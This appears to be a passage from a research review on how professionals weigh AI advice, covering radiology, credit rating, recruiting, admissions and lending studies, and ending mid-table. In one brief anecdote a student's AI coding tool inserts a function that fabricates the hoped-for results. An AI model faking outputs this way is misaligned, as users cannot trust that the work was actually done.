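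The difference of about 11 points between Capgemini's 43% trust figure and Convr's 53.6% adoption figure is meaningless, because Capgemini counted underwriters with a certain attitude and habit, while Convr, two years later, counted professionals who had AI in at least one workflow. Adoption figures also depend heavily on how adoption is defined. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Accenture, which Carrier Management also describes, fewer than 15% of underwriting executives said they were using most of the AI capabilities listed.

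Two separate questions to the same people about the same tool would show more. Suppose 40% of an insurer's underwriters say they trust its pricing model and 70% say they regularly follow it. At least 30% must be following it without trusting it, because those who trust it can account for only 40 of the 70 points. The share could be as high as 60%, if everyone who distrusts the model follows it. With *T* for the share who trust the tool and *U* for the share who follow it,

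*U* − *T* ≤ share who follow without trusting ≤ the smaller of *U* and 1 − *T*

(If *T* is larger than *U*, the lower limit is zero.) Even when the totals are equal, such as when half the underwriters trust the model and half follow it, the followers could all trust it or all distrust it. The insurer would have to compare each person's answers to find out.

A survey could match each underwriter's answers to her record of overrides, but many insurers would have no such record. Capgemini's *The Moment of AI Truth for Property & Casualty Insurance*, a release about the firm's 2026 report, says that 42% of insurers track no AI metrics.

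Following a distrusted tool can be sensible for someone who would do worse alone, so even an exact count of the people who do this would not show that they were making a mistake. To see whether people use a tool's answer or merely receive it, researchers have to watch them work.

### Three radiology departments with similar tools

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. The radiologists worked in three departments, diagnosing lung cancer, breast cancer and delays in children's bone growth. The researchers took notes on more than 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews.

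In all three departments, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the tool's. The observers could therefore see this first judgement, which is missing from most underwriting records. Each tool used neural networks, had good published results, and gave its answer without reasons.

When the tool agreed with them, radiologists felt relieved and moved on. But it disagreed in most of the cases the researchers watched. A colleague who disagrees can explain why, but the tools for lung and breast cancer only marked a spot on the image. One breast radiologist could not understand why the tool had marked certain calcium deposits and ignored others that looked identical to her. Because the tool's result conflicted with her own opinion and came with no explanation, she was less certain than before she saw it.

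The lung radiologists dealt with this by investigating the tool's answer. They were looking for nodules, small growths that can look much like blood vessels or bone on a CT scan. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they enlarged it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In one case, the tool marked three possible nodules that the radiologist had not. He examined each one, added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices", and found that these radiologists regularly changed their first opinion as a result.

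Radiologists in the department that used the tool most valued it, but they also checked it more carefully than other departments did. When it failed to load one afternoon, one radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, and only reluctantly finished her report without it. Another radiologist in the department asked how anyone could "trust the machine that much" when the doctor was still responsible.

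Breast radiologists each read images for more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They glanced at the tool's marks and usually dismissed them, because they had learned over the years that it marked old scars and harmless deposits. They also disregarded the tool when it failed to mark something that worried them. One radiologist recalled a patient because of a spot the tool had not marked. A week later, after more images, a colleague judged the spot benign. The tool may have been right not to mark it, but nobody could be sure without long-term follow-up.

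The bone-age radiologists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. Their tool gave answers in years and months, which baffled them because their own method was not that precise. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new in either, and kept her answer. According to published studies, the tool matched radiologists' judgements of normal or abnormal growth in over 95% of test cases, but this did not help her decide which estimate was right for this boy.

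Lebovitz and colleagues write in their summary that people who did not investigate the tool's answers either accepted or ignored them blindly. But in almost all the cases they describe from the breast and bone-age departments, radiologists ignored the tool.

Radiologists in all three departments were positive about adopting AI, so general attitudes do not explain the difference. The researchers suggest three other factors: whether the tool could reduce radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. These are plausible, but three departments are too few to separate their effects. For example, lung radiologists had both a hard search and detailed scans for checking the tool's marks, while bone-age radiologists had a single X-ray and a task they considered simple.

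The study also shows that asking professionals whether they use a tool might reveal little about how much they rely on it. Radiologists in all three departments opened the tool's results, so they could all have truthfully said that they used it, but those in two of the departments then mostly ignored the results.

Underwriters often see the tool's recommendation before they form their own opinion, and this could reverse the effect of time pressure. Breast radiologists in a hurry kept the opinions they had already formed, but an underwriter in this position has no earlier opinion to keep, so when she is rushed the easiest thing is to accept the recommendation. Her ability to question the tool also depends on what is in the file. If it contains an inspection report and several years of accounts, she has something to investigate, as the lung radiologists did. With only a score, she is closer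 to the position of the bone-age radiologists.

### Software engineers who answer for the code

Responsibility came up again in interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company, reported in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026). About a year earlier, the company had begun introducing AI tools for writing code and documents. It did not order anyone to use them, but it appointed "AI ambassadors" to promote them and had staff assess themselves on a five-level scale that ended with AI agents carrying out whole tasks. One senior manager described people's progress up the scale as a success. A test manager found the measurement offensive and thought people used AI partly out of fear, because the news was full of layoffs.

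All ten software engineers expressed what the researchers call accountability anxiety, the worry of having to vouch for work they did not fully understand. One had to connect an app to the notification systems of two kinds of phone and had no idea how. Knowing the AI would propose a solution relieved his stress about starting, but he then worried about whether it would work and whether he could stand behind it. Another read the AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and felt he was working harder than before. A third said the work would go much faster if engineers were not responsible for the code.

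Accountability led these engineers to check more, but fear of blame can also make people follow advice they think is wrong. The engineers may have responded differently because they are responsible for faults in the code regardless of who or what wrote it, and probably risk little by discarding the tool's draft.

Unclear rules, by contrast, could discourage people from using the tools. One project manager had heard colleagues say that they did not use them because they did not know what the company allowed. Low use of a tool can therefore reflect worry about breaking a rule, even among people who think the tool works well.

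The count of ten out of ten needs some caution. Alami and colleagues counted an engineer if a single passage in the interview expressed the worry, and their list of follow-up questions included how people experienced being responsible for code they had not written. The company's AI programme director recruited the volunteers and knew who they were, which may have made some of them less frank about her programme. The interviews show that the worry was common among these engineers, but not how often it led them to catch a mistake.

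### Graduate students who keep using a tool they distrust

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) studied reluctant use directly in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewing 36 graduate student workers at an American research university between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, and 35 of the 36 named invented answers as a risk. One student said they could not trust the model because it only produced words according to probabilities, but still used it for translation, coding and preparing for a visit to the bank.

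The researchers describe a cycle. The model fails, the user finds a way to limit the damage, and then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, until the next failure. One doctoral student had AI write so much statistical code that the student forgot how to set up a basic data table. Later, a graph did not change when the student gave it different data, because the AI had inserted a function that generated the results the student was hoping to see. After that, the student went back to documentation and programming forums, and used the AI only when those didn't help.

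Others were selective too. Of the 36 participants, 31 checked answers against sources other than a language model, and 22 had stopped using the models for particular tasks after too much trouble. Their reasons for continuing were mostly practical. Thirty-three said they could keep the models for suitable tasks, typically tedious ones where mistakes would do little harm, and 29 mentioned efficiency. Demands from their institution came up in 17 interviews, and their peers' use of AI came up in 15. Nine of the 15 who spoke English as a foreign language said the models put them on more equal terms with native speakers.

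Viana and colleagues conclude that continued use is a form of compliance, because students who refuse to use AI fall behind those who use it. Their counts only partly support this. Fewer than half of the students mentioned institutional demands, and the two most common reasons would apply even without competition. Someone who distrusts a tool can still sensibly use it for tasks where its mistakes do little harm.

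The researchers reply that if the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, users would not need to keep defending their use of the tools. But an hour-long interview about a tool's risks gives even people who are content with the trade-off a reason to defend their use. Individual accounts are better evidence that people use AI under pressure. One student normally brainstormed without AI but used it once when exhausted, because the job allowed no break. Another said that in a competitive market, someone else would use it if they didn't.

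These students could usually choose which tasks to give the model. An underwriter cannot avoid seeing a score that her employer attaches to every file, though she can distrust it more on a $400,000 loan than on a $4,000 one.

### What people can report about themselves

Interviews can reveal people's reasons for using a tool, and pressure that doesn't show up in usage figures. The Danish company could count how many employees had reached each level of its scale, but the count would not have shown that some of them were acting out of fear.

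People's accounts of benefits are less reliable. Alami and colleagues cite research by Vaithilingam and colleagues, which found that programmers may value an AI tool even when their measured results are no better. The same could be true of the senior underwriters who said AI had improved their decisions, and those who saw no improvement could also be wrong.

Errors are even harder to report, because people can describe only the ones they notice. The student with the faulty graph discovered the invented function because the graph would not change. If the graph had changed plausibly, the student might have published the result and told the interviewers that the code worked.

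A professional can estimate a tool's error rate accurately while being mistaken about which recommendations were wrong. In the earlier example of a hundred files, the underwriter overrode 8 recommendations. If a researcher asked her how often the tool was wrong, she might well answer 8 times in 100, which is close to the true figure of 10. But the tool was right on 5 of the 8 files where she overrode it, and she followed it on 7 of the 10 it got wrong.

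## Experiments that test how well experts judge AI advice

Underwriting records usually lack cases with known answers and the expert's first judgement, but experimenters can supply both. The experiments most similar to underwriting ask people to rate companies' credit.

### Rating companies' credit

*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports two main studies and four supplementary ones. Participants rated companies' credit with advice from an AI tool that was more accurate than they were. Each study had three sessions, so the researchers could see how reliance on the tool changed with practice.

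*When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, an earlier conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues, describes two experiments on the same task. They recruited MBA students and senior business students in South Korea, 257 of whom finished all three sessions. Over about two months, participants rated 30 anonymous companies on a 20-grade scale, using 18 facts about each, such as its assets, sales and location. The tool used the same facts, and its typical error was about 2.5 grades. Participants gave a first rating, saw the tool's rating, and then said whether they would accept the advice and change their own. Only those who said yes could revise. Participants earned about $14 for taking part and could earn roughly $45 to $90 more for doing well.

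They said yes on 2,520 of 7,710 ratings, or about one in three. Some of the refusals made little difference, because their first rating was already close to the tool's.

In the journal article, participants' first ratings moved closer to the tool's over the three sessions, even though they gave those ratings before seeing its advice. They seem to have learned something about how the tool weighed the facts. In the conference paper, this happened only among people who saw just the 18 facts. Their gap from the tool narrowed by about 0.04 of a grade with each company, after allowing for differences between sessions. Among people who also saw the company's rating from the previous year, the gap widened by 0.08 of a grade.

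Practice did not remove anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one has in mind. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the gap between a person's first rating and the tool's rating that the person closed. Someone who started at grade 8, saw the tool's rating of 12 and settled on 9 had closed a quarter of the gap. People were more likely to revise when the gap was larger, but those who revised closed a smaller share of it. This second effect was slight in the conference data, where each extra grade in the gap cut the share by 0.2 percentage points for people without the previous year's rating and by 1.4 points for people with it.

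Lee and colleagues suggest that people look for facts that support their first rating and stop adjusting once they reach a number that seems acceptable. The researchers did not measure confidence, so this explanation is untested. The feedback may also not have been detailed enough. Participants saw only their overall performance at the end of each session, so they could not learn which kinds of company the tool rated well.

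Distrust of AI in particular is an unlikely explanation. *The Confidence Equation*, the team's own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people stuck to their first estimates slightly more when the adviser was human. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results, though those employees may not have been credit analysts.

Moving only part of the way toward the tool's answer isn't always a mistake. If a participant's typical error is 4 grades, the tool's is 2.5, and the two err independently, the most accurate weighted average puts 72% of the weight on the tool. The participant would then move 72% of the way from their own rating to the tool's. But the participants and the tool worked from the same 18 facts, so their errors were probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the tool rises to 90%, because the participant's own rating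 adds less new information.

People who moved further towards the tool's ratings made smaller errors. This was almost bound to happen because the tool was more accurate than its users, so it does not show that they could tell its accurate ratings from its inaccurate ones.

### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) examines much more closely how professionals combine a tool's opinion with their own. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. For each possible condition, they rated its likelihood on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

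Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether she also saw the AI's probability for each condition and whether she saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four combinations. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and never used clinical histories. Like a loan officer's soft information, the history could help the human but was missing from the tool.

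To establish the right answers, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to assess the same patients, and counted a condition as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The panel could be wrong about a patient, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and the results held under several other ways of defining the right answer.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 saw every patient in all four combinations, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the case. The last 35 read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare the same radiologist's opinions of the same case with and without the AI.

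On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When one patient had a condition and another did not, it gave the first a higher probability of having the condition 85% of the time. Combining its probability with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have raised that to 88%.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Having the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%, but made no detectable difference to how well they used the AI.

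The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI helped when it was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. It did harm when it gave a mid-range probability, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there. The radiologists must have been combining the evidence incorrectly, because someone who combines it correctly can ignore whatever is useless, and so cannot do worse on average by receiving more.

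### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues described the mistakes with a formula from the economist David Grether. The formula uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds are the odds she would give without the AI. The strength of the AI's evidence is the number by which its score should multiply those odds. A radiologist who reasons correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows.

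The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight (*d* = 0.87) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (*b* = 0.26), an error they call automation neglect. This error alone cannot explain the harm. The researchers prove that a person who gives her own opinion full weight and adjusts it in the right direction, but not far enough, makes decisions at least as good as she would have made without the tool.

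The harm came from a second error. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists treated the AI's opinion as if it came from separate evidence. But the AI's opinion was based on the same X-ray they were reading, so they had already taken into account much of what it detected.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of a bank's applicants default, so the odds of default are 1 to 9. A loan officer reads a bakery's bank statements and puts its risk at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so the statements have tripled the odds. A scoring model uses the same statements and also gives 25%. If the score reflects nothing she missed, she should stay at 25%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she triples the odds again and gets 1 to 1, or a risk of 50%.

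If the model had used different but equally strong evidence, such as the owner's record with other lenders, 50% would have been correct. The table includes the result if she also gives the model a weight of 0.26, as the radiologists did, while keeping full weight on her own opinion.

| | Model read the same statements | Model had separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk | 25% | 50% |
| Officer assumes separate evidence and gives it full weight | 50% | 50% |
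| Officer assumes separate evidence and gives it a weight of 0.26 | 31% | 31% |

The low weight hides much of the double counting in the first column, but in the second it wastes most of the useful information the model could add. Telling her to trust the model more would therefore help on some files and do harm on others.

Double counting can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the risk at 40% and the model's more accurate analysis of the same statements gives 25%. Her estimate should fall. But if she treats the score as new evidence of risk, her estimate rises to 47%, even with the low weight, because 25% is well above the bank's average of 10%. Similarly, when the AI gave a condition a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing that number raised the radiologists' own estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

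Agarwal and colleagues grouped the repeated readings by what this error would do. In 24.7% of them, treating the AI's evidence as separate would move radiologists' estimates in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI brought radiologists 11.1 percentage points closer to the panel's answer. In 53.8%, the error would move estimates in the right direction but could overshoot, and radiologists ended 3.3 points further away. In the remaining 21.5%, it would move estimates in the wrong direction, and radiologists ended 4.3 points further away. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these effects add up to almost zero.

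The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it depends on a statistical estimate of what each radiologist should have concluded. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly about probabilities or misunderstood what information the AI had. Any such misunderstanding would have occurred despite an introduction in which the researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, described its accuracy and showed them 50 examples of its output.

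### When a better tool leads to worse decisions

Radiologists made too little use of a good tool. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people instead stop thinking when a tool is good. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, and asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematical skills. He randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect tool, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which kind they had.

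Recruiters with better AI judged job applications less accurately than those with weaker AI. The recruiters with weaker AI spent more time and effort on each application, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they learned to work with the tool.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a trade-off between accuracy and effort, much like the one Holstein and colleagues model. He assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which is optimistic, but his argument doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a recruiter is right 85% of the time when she reads carefully, and she will read carefully only if it raises her accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

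| Tool's accuracy | What the recruiter does | Accuracy of her decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Reads carefully | 85% |
| 80% | Accepts the recommendation | 80% |
| 90% | Accepts the recommendation | 90% |

Improving the tool from 70% to 80% makes her decisions worse, but improving it to 90% makes them better than they were at 70%. The tool does harm only when it is accurate enough to discourage effort but less accurate than a careful person. To tell whether its tool is in this range, an employer must know how accurate its staff are when they read files carefully.

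Laziness does not explain all the results, because recruiters given a perfect tool would have got every answer right by copying it. Their mistakes must have come from departing from its advice. The findings came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves. This helped them improve on the weaker tool's advice, but when the tool was better, they relied on it too little and were less accurate than inexperienced colleagues.

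### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

Both experiments used cases that had no consequences for a patient or an applicant. The experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the credit-rating researchers) used 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and gave its admissions officers applicant scores from 1 to 10, based on how likely someone with a similar record would have been to get in before.

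The researchers trained two models in the same way on slightly different past data, because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. The same applicant might get a 6 from one model and an 8 from the other, purely because the training data differed. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

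If officers had followed the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have been admitted more often. On average, they had no meaningful advantage, even when the models disagreed substantially.

This is reassuring about arbitrary scores, but it does not show that the officers used the tool well. They may have ignored it, or used it only to decide which applications to read first, which was one of the university's intended uses. They may also have recognised that it mostly summarised academic records they were about to read themselves, in which case they were right to give it little weight, since they would otherwise have counted the same information twice. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer that would show which of these happened.

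The result also depends on how the university presented the score. No applicant advanced or dropped out because of it, and officers had essays and recommendation letters to consider. An underwriting tool's recommendation to decline a file is harder to set aside, because the underwriter has to accept or reject it. Lee and colleagues cite research on experts elsewhere who do respond to scores. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, though they were lenient with young defendants and used the scores less over time. Child welfare hotline staff studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues had at least some ability to tell good advice from bad. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

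### Stated trust and measured reliance

Surveys of underwriters raise the possibility that people follow tools they distrust. The radiologists instead underused a tool that most of them did not seem to distrust. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice, yet on average they gave its evidence about a quarter of the proper weight. These figures cover the whole group, so they do not show whether the 16% who thought the AI was inaccurate relied on it less than the others.

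In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared each participant's attitude towards AI with their behaviour. They asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to delegate to it, then watched them work with an AI agent for 30 minutes. The task, which an American software company had used in hiring, was to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions.

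Without guidance, the agent would make up a definition of leaving from some of the data and then use the same data to predict it. For instance, it might label people with few meetings as leavers and then find that having few meetings predicts leaving. The resulting accuracy of over 90% is meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

How involved people stayed in the work was only weakly related to how willing they said they were to delegate, and much more strongly related to what they actually delegated. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid solution. People who trusted the agent felt more confident and satisfied and found the work less taxing, but reviewers did not rate their work higher. The study had 20 participants, so the researchers treat these results as hypotheses to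 test.

### Why some experts follow too little and others too much

AI advice can mislead experts as much when it agrees with them as when it disagrees. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 expert trivia players in a tournament where each team chose two AI teammates. On some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw the AIs' answers with stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They usually chose well, passing up a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when the humans started with a wrong answer and one of the two AIs agreed with it, they failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially likely to make this mistake.

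In the credit-rating studies, participants were much more likely to follow the tool when its advice was close to the company's previous rating. Agreement between sources is better evidence when they are independent, but last year's rating and this year's advice may rest on much the same accounts. Similarly, an underwriter's first impression, pricing model and expiring premium may all agree because they rest on the same information.

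When a trivia team and an AI disagreed, choosing between them by the AI's stated confidence was little better than tossing a coin. One AI was 90% confident that a clue about a man in a multicoloured top hat referred to Willy Wonka, but the answer was Christ. The team immediately muted the AI, which stopped it from answering other questions on its own.

Such reactions can come too late or go too far. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of muting decisions came late, after the AI might already have lost points. Another 18% came early, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game. The same players therefore often relied on the AI slightly too much and occasionally far too little. Muting still raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

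People who answer before seeing advice tend to stick to their first answer, as the credit-rating participants did. This cannot fully explain under-reliance, because many of the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities together with the X-ray, and the AI did not improve their average accuracy either. Showing underwriters the score first is not necessarily better, because they may anchor on it instead of on their own opinion.

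The difficulty of a case matters partly because it affects how confident the expert is. The AI improved radiologists' judgements on cases where they would have been unsure without it, but worsened them on cases where they would have been confident that a condition was absent. In those confident cases, an AI score of 30% can make them doubt a correct judgement. Similarly, an uncertain score may be more harmful when an underwriter is sure of a routine file than when they are struggling with an unusual trade.

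Experience has no consistent effect on how well experts judge AI advice. In Ma and colleagues' study, people who knew data science broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's work, while novices more often handed over important decisions. Experienced recruiters did well with a weak tool but badly with a strong one. Yu and colleagues later reanalysed the radiologist data and found that neither personal characteristics nor unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the AI. An insurer's senior underwriters may therefore not be the best users of a tool.

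### What laboratory stakes leave out

Low stakes do not seem to have made the radiologists careless. They knew the X-rays came from past patients, but they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read them. Some could win a $120 bonus for accurate answers, but this did not significantly change the results.

However, a bonus for accuracy is a poor substitute for the blame professionals can face at work, because an error affects the bonus equally whether the radiologist followed the AI or overrode it. Neither the radiologists nor the credit-rating participants had to justify an override to a manager, or explain a missed tumour or a defaulted loan after ignoring a warning. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of having to explain such an error makes people follow advice they privately doubt. Professionals who give a tool too little weight in an experiment could therefore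 give it too much at work, even if their opinion of its accuracy is the same.

The experiments also removed much of the pressure on experts' attention. Radiologists had no time limit, took just under three minutes per patient, and were not interrupted by colleagues or phone calls. The recruiters judged only mathematical ability and had no reason to weigh a candidate's other strengths. An underwriter with thirty files waiting first has to decide which ones to read carefully, and the experiments measured only mistakes that come after that decision.

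## Lending and insurance records: when human overrides help and when they hurt

Company records come from real work, with the pressures that the experiments left out. But when a loan officer overrides a recommendation, the records show only how her own decision turned out, so researchers have to work out what would have happened if she had followed the tool. Some compare randomly assigned groups, while others estimate the missing result, which requires more caution.

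### When software replaces the underwriter

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced software that could decide on loan applications without a person. The lender sent each application at random to either the software or a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often.

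Both figures are relative. In an earlier conference presentation of the work, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that the human underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and that the software's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable. The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower and an interest rate 0.44 points higher. The experiment covered about two million applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans.

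Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender competed with other lenders for car dealers' loans, and offering a lower interest rate made it more likely to win. When high-risk borrowers wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher rate. An underwriter who wanted to win the loan could keep it just below 125% and offer a competitive rate. Just below the limit, the human underwriters' borrowers were unusually risky, with lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies, yet they paid lower rates than the software would have charged. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower and were 7.5 points more profitable.

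The software also did better on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues define as those whose outcomes are hard to predict. Underwriters and the software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the software's stayed fairly steady.

This counts against the common advice to automate routine files and give difficult ones to people. A file's outcome can be hard to predict even when the file contains nothing that a person can interpret better than the software can. The lender bought its loans from dealers, so its underwriters probably had little contact with borrowers and little chance to learn why a borrower's income had dropped, for example.

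The results also cover only the loans each side made. The human underwriters' lower rates may have won business that the software lost, which average profit per loan does not measure. The software's profitability was 29.1%, against 26.4% for the underwriters, so it could make up to 9% fewer loans of the same size before its total profit fell below theirs.

### When overriding becomes easier

Suppliers often let business customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that used Credit2B, a credit-scoring platform. A neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time. The platform used this estimate to produce a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, too many for its staff to study one by one.

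At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a random half of the suppliers a slider running from "Conservative" to "Aggressive", with a marker in the middle at the recommended limit. Staff could drag the marker right to raise a customer's limit or left to lower it. Staff were told by email and in an online seminar to do this if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers continued to see a single number.

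Suppliers could already override the recommendation, but many used the platform's credit report to document each loan, and some needed a senior manager's approval to lend a different amount. The slider changed the limit in the report itself, so the paperwork still matched the loan. In the blame formula, the slider lowered *c*, the effort of an override.

Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than those without it. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

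Over the next two months, the share of credit on which their customers fell behind dropped by 13% more than at the other suppliers, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit-scoring company, also rose by two to three points more.

The gains came from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough information about those companies from public sources. If so, staff helped when the tool had little data on a company, which is not the case for every small private company.

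Overrides had the opposite effect on customers who bought from many competing suppliers. These customers' payments got worse at suppliers with the slider. But orders at those suppliers grew by 68% more than at the others, so staff may have knowingly accepted late payment to win sales. The order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so the researchers could not check whether the extra orders came from customers who paid late. The model predicted only payment, so an override that looks like a mistake by that standard may still have been good for the supplier.

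The slider's effect bears on why people follow tools they doubt. Making overrides easier improved the results, which suggests that some staff had useful information but had not been acting on it. If they had followed the recommendations only because they had nothing to add, the change should not have helped. Staff did not seem to especially distrust the model. In a survey beforehand, they rated their satisfaction with its scores at 7.2 out of 10 on average, although only 14% replied.

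The slider also came with encouragement to think about private information, which could have helped by itself. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They had not preregistered the comparisons between customer types, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Because assignment was random, this is still the best evidence that letting people depart from a credit tool can improve results, at least for trade credit over two months.

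### Estimating what the AI would have earned

At the Chinese lender studied in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought people back to work alongside the AI, partly because a cap on interest rates prevented the AI from setting high enough rates for risky borrowers, and partly because competition pushed the lender towards customers for whom soft information mattered more.

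The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and at what amount, interest rate and length. The lender assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down her reasons. The researchers studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers set a credit limit of 161,846 yuan where the AI recommended 126,947, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight months longer to repay.

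No borrower received the AI's terms, so the researchers had to estimate what the AI would have earned. They started with the actual profit, the present value of everything the borrower paid minus the amount lent, and then changed three things:

- They scaled the amount borrowed by the ratio of the AI's credit limit to the officer's, because people with higher limits tend to borrow more.
- They scaled the repayments of principal by the same ratio, which assumes that the borrower would have been just as reliable on the AI's terms.
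- They replaced the officer's interest rate with the AI's. If the AI had recommended rejection, they assumed that the money went to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate.

In the researchers' example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The client borrowed 100,000, and the lender made a profit of 5,933 yuan. With the AI's limit, the client would have borrowed 50,000, for an estimated profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer therefore added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 yuan for every 100 lent.

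The officer earned more because she lent more. Her loan made 5.9 yuan for every 100 lent, while the AI's would have made 7.0. If the lender had money to spare, the larger loan was a gain. But if it could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to an equally good client on the AI's terms, the two smaller loans would have earned 6,982 yuan, which is 1,049 more than hers earned.

Across all the loans, the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 for the AI. Loan size explains much more of the variation in the officers' contribution than interest rate does. Approving loans that the AI would have rejected also seemed to add value, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the loans' amount, rate and length. Many of the other findings also weakened when the researchers assumed instead that clients would borrow the same amount unless the AI's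 limit prevented it.

The method also gives the AI too little credit for rejecting bad borrowers. If the AI recommended rejection and the borrower then paid late, the estimate counts the late payment against the AI too. This matters less at this lender, which nearly always recovers the principal. Its collectors visit debtors and may contact their relatives, and it sues if that fails. The same overrides might be much more expensive for a lender that lost the principal on bad loans.

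### What the officers added and what they lost

Results varied widely around the average, and the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans. The researchers used the officers' written reasons and the circumstances of each decision to look for what distinguished the good changes from the bad ones.

The table shows how much the officer's contribution, in yuan per 100 yuan lent, differed when each feature was present. Parentheses mark estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

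| Feature of the loan or decision | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | +0.37 | (+0.26) | +0.48 |
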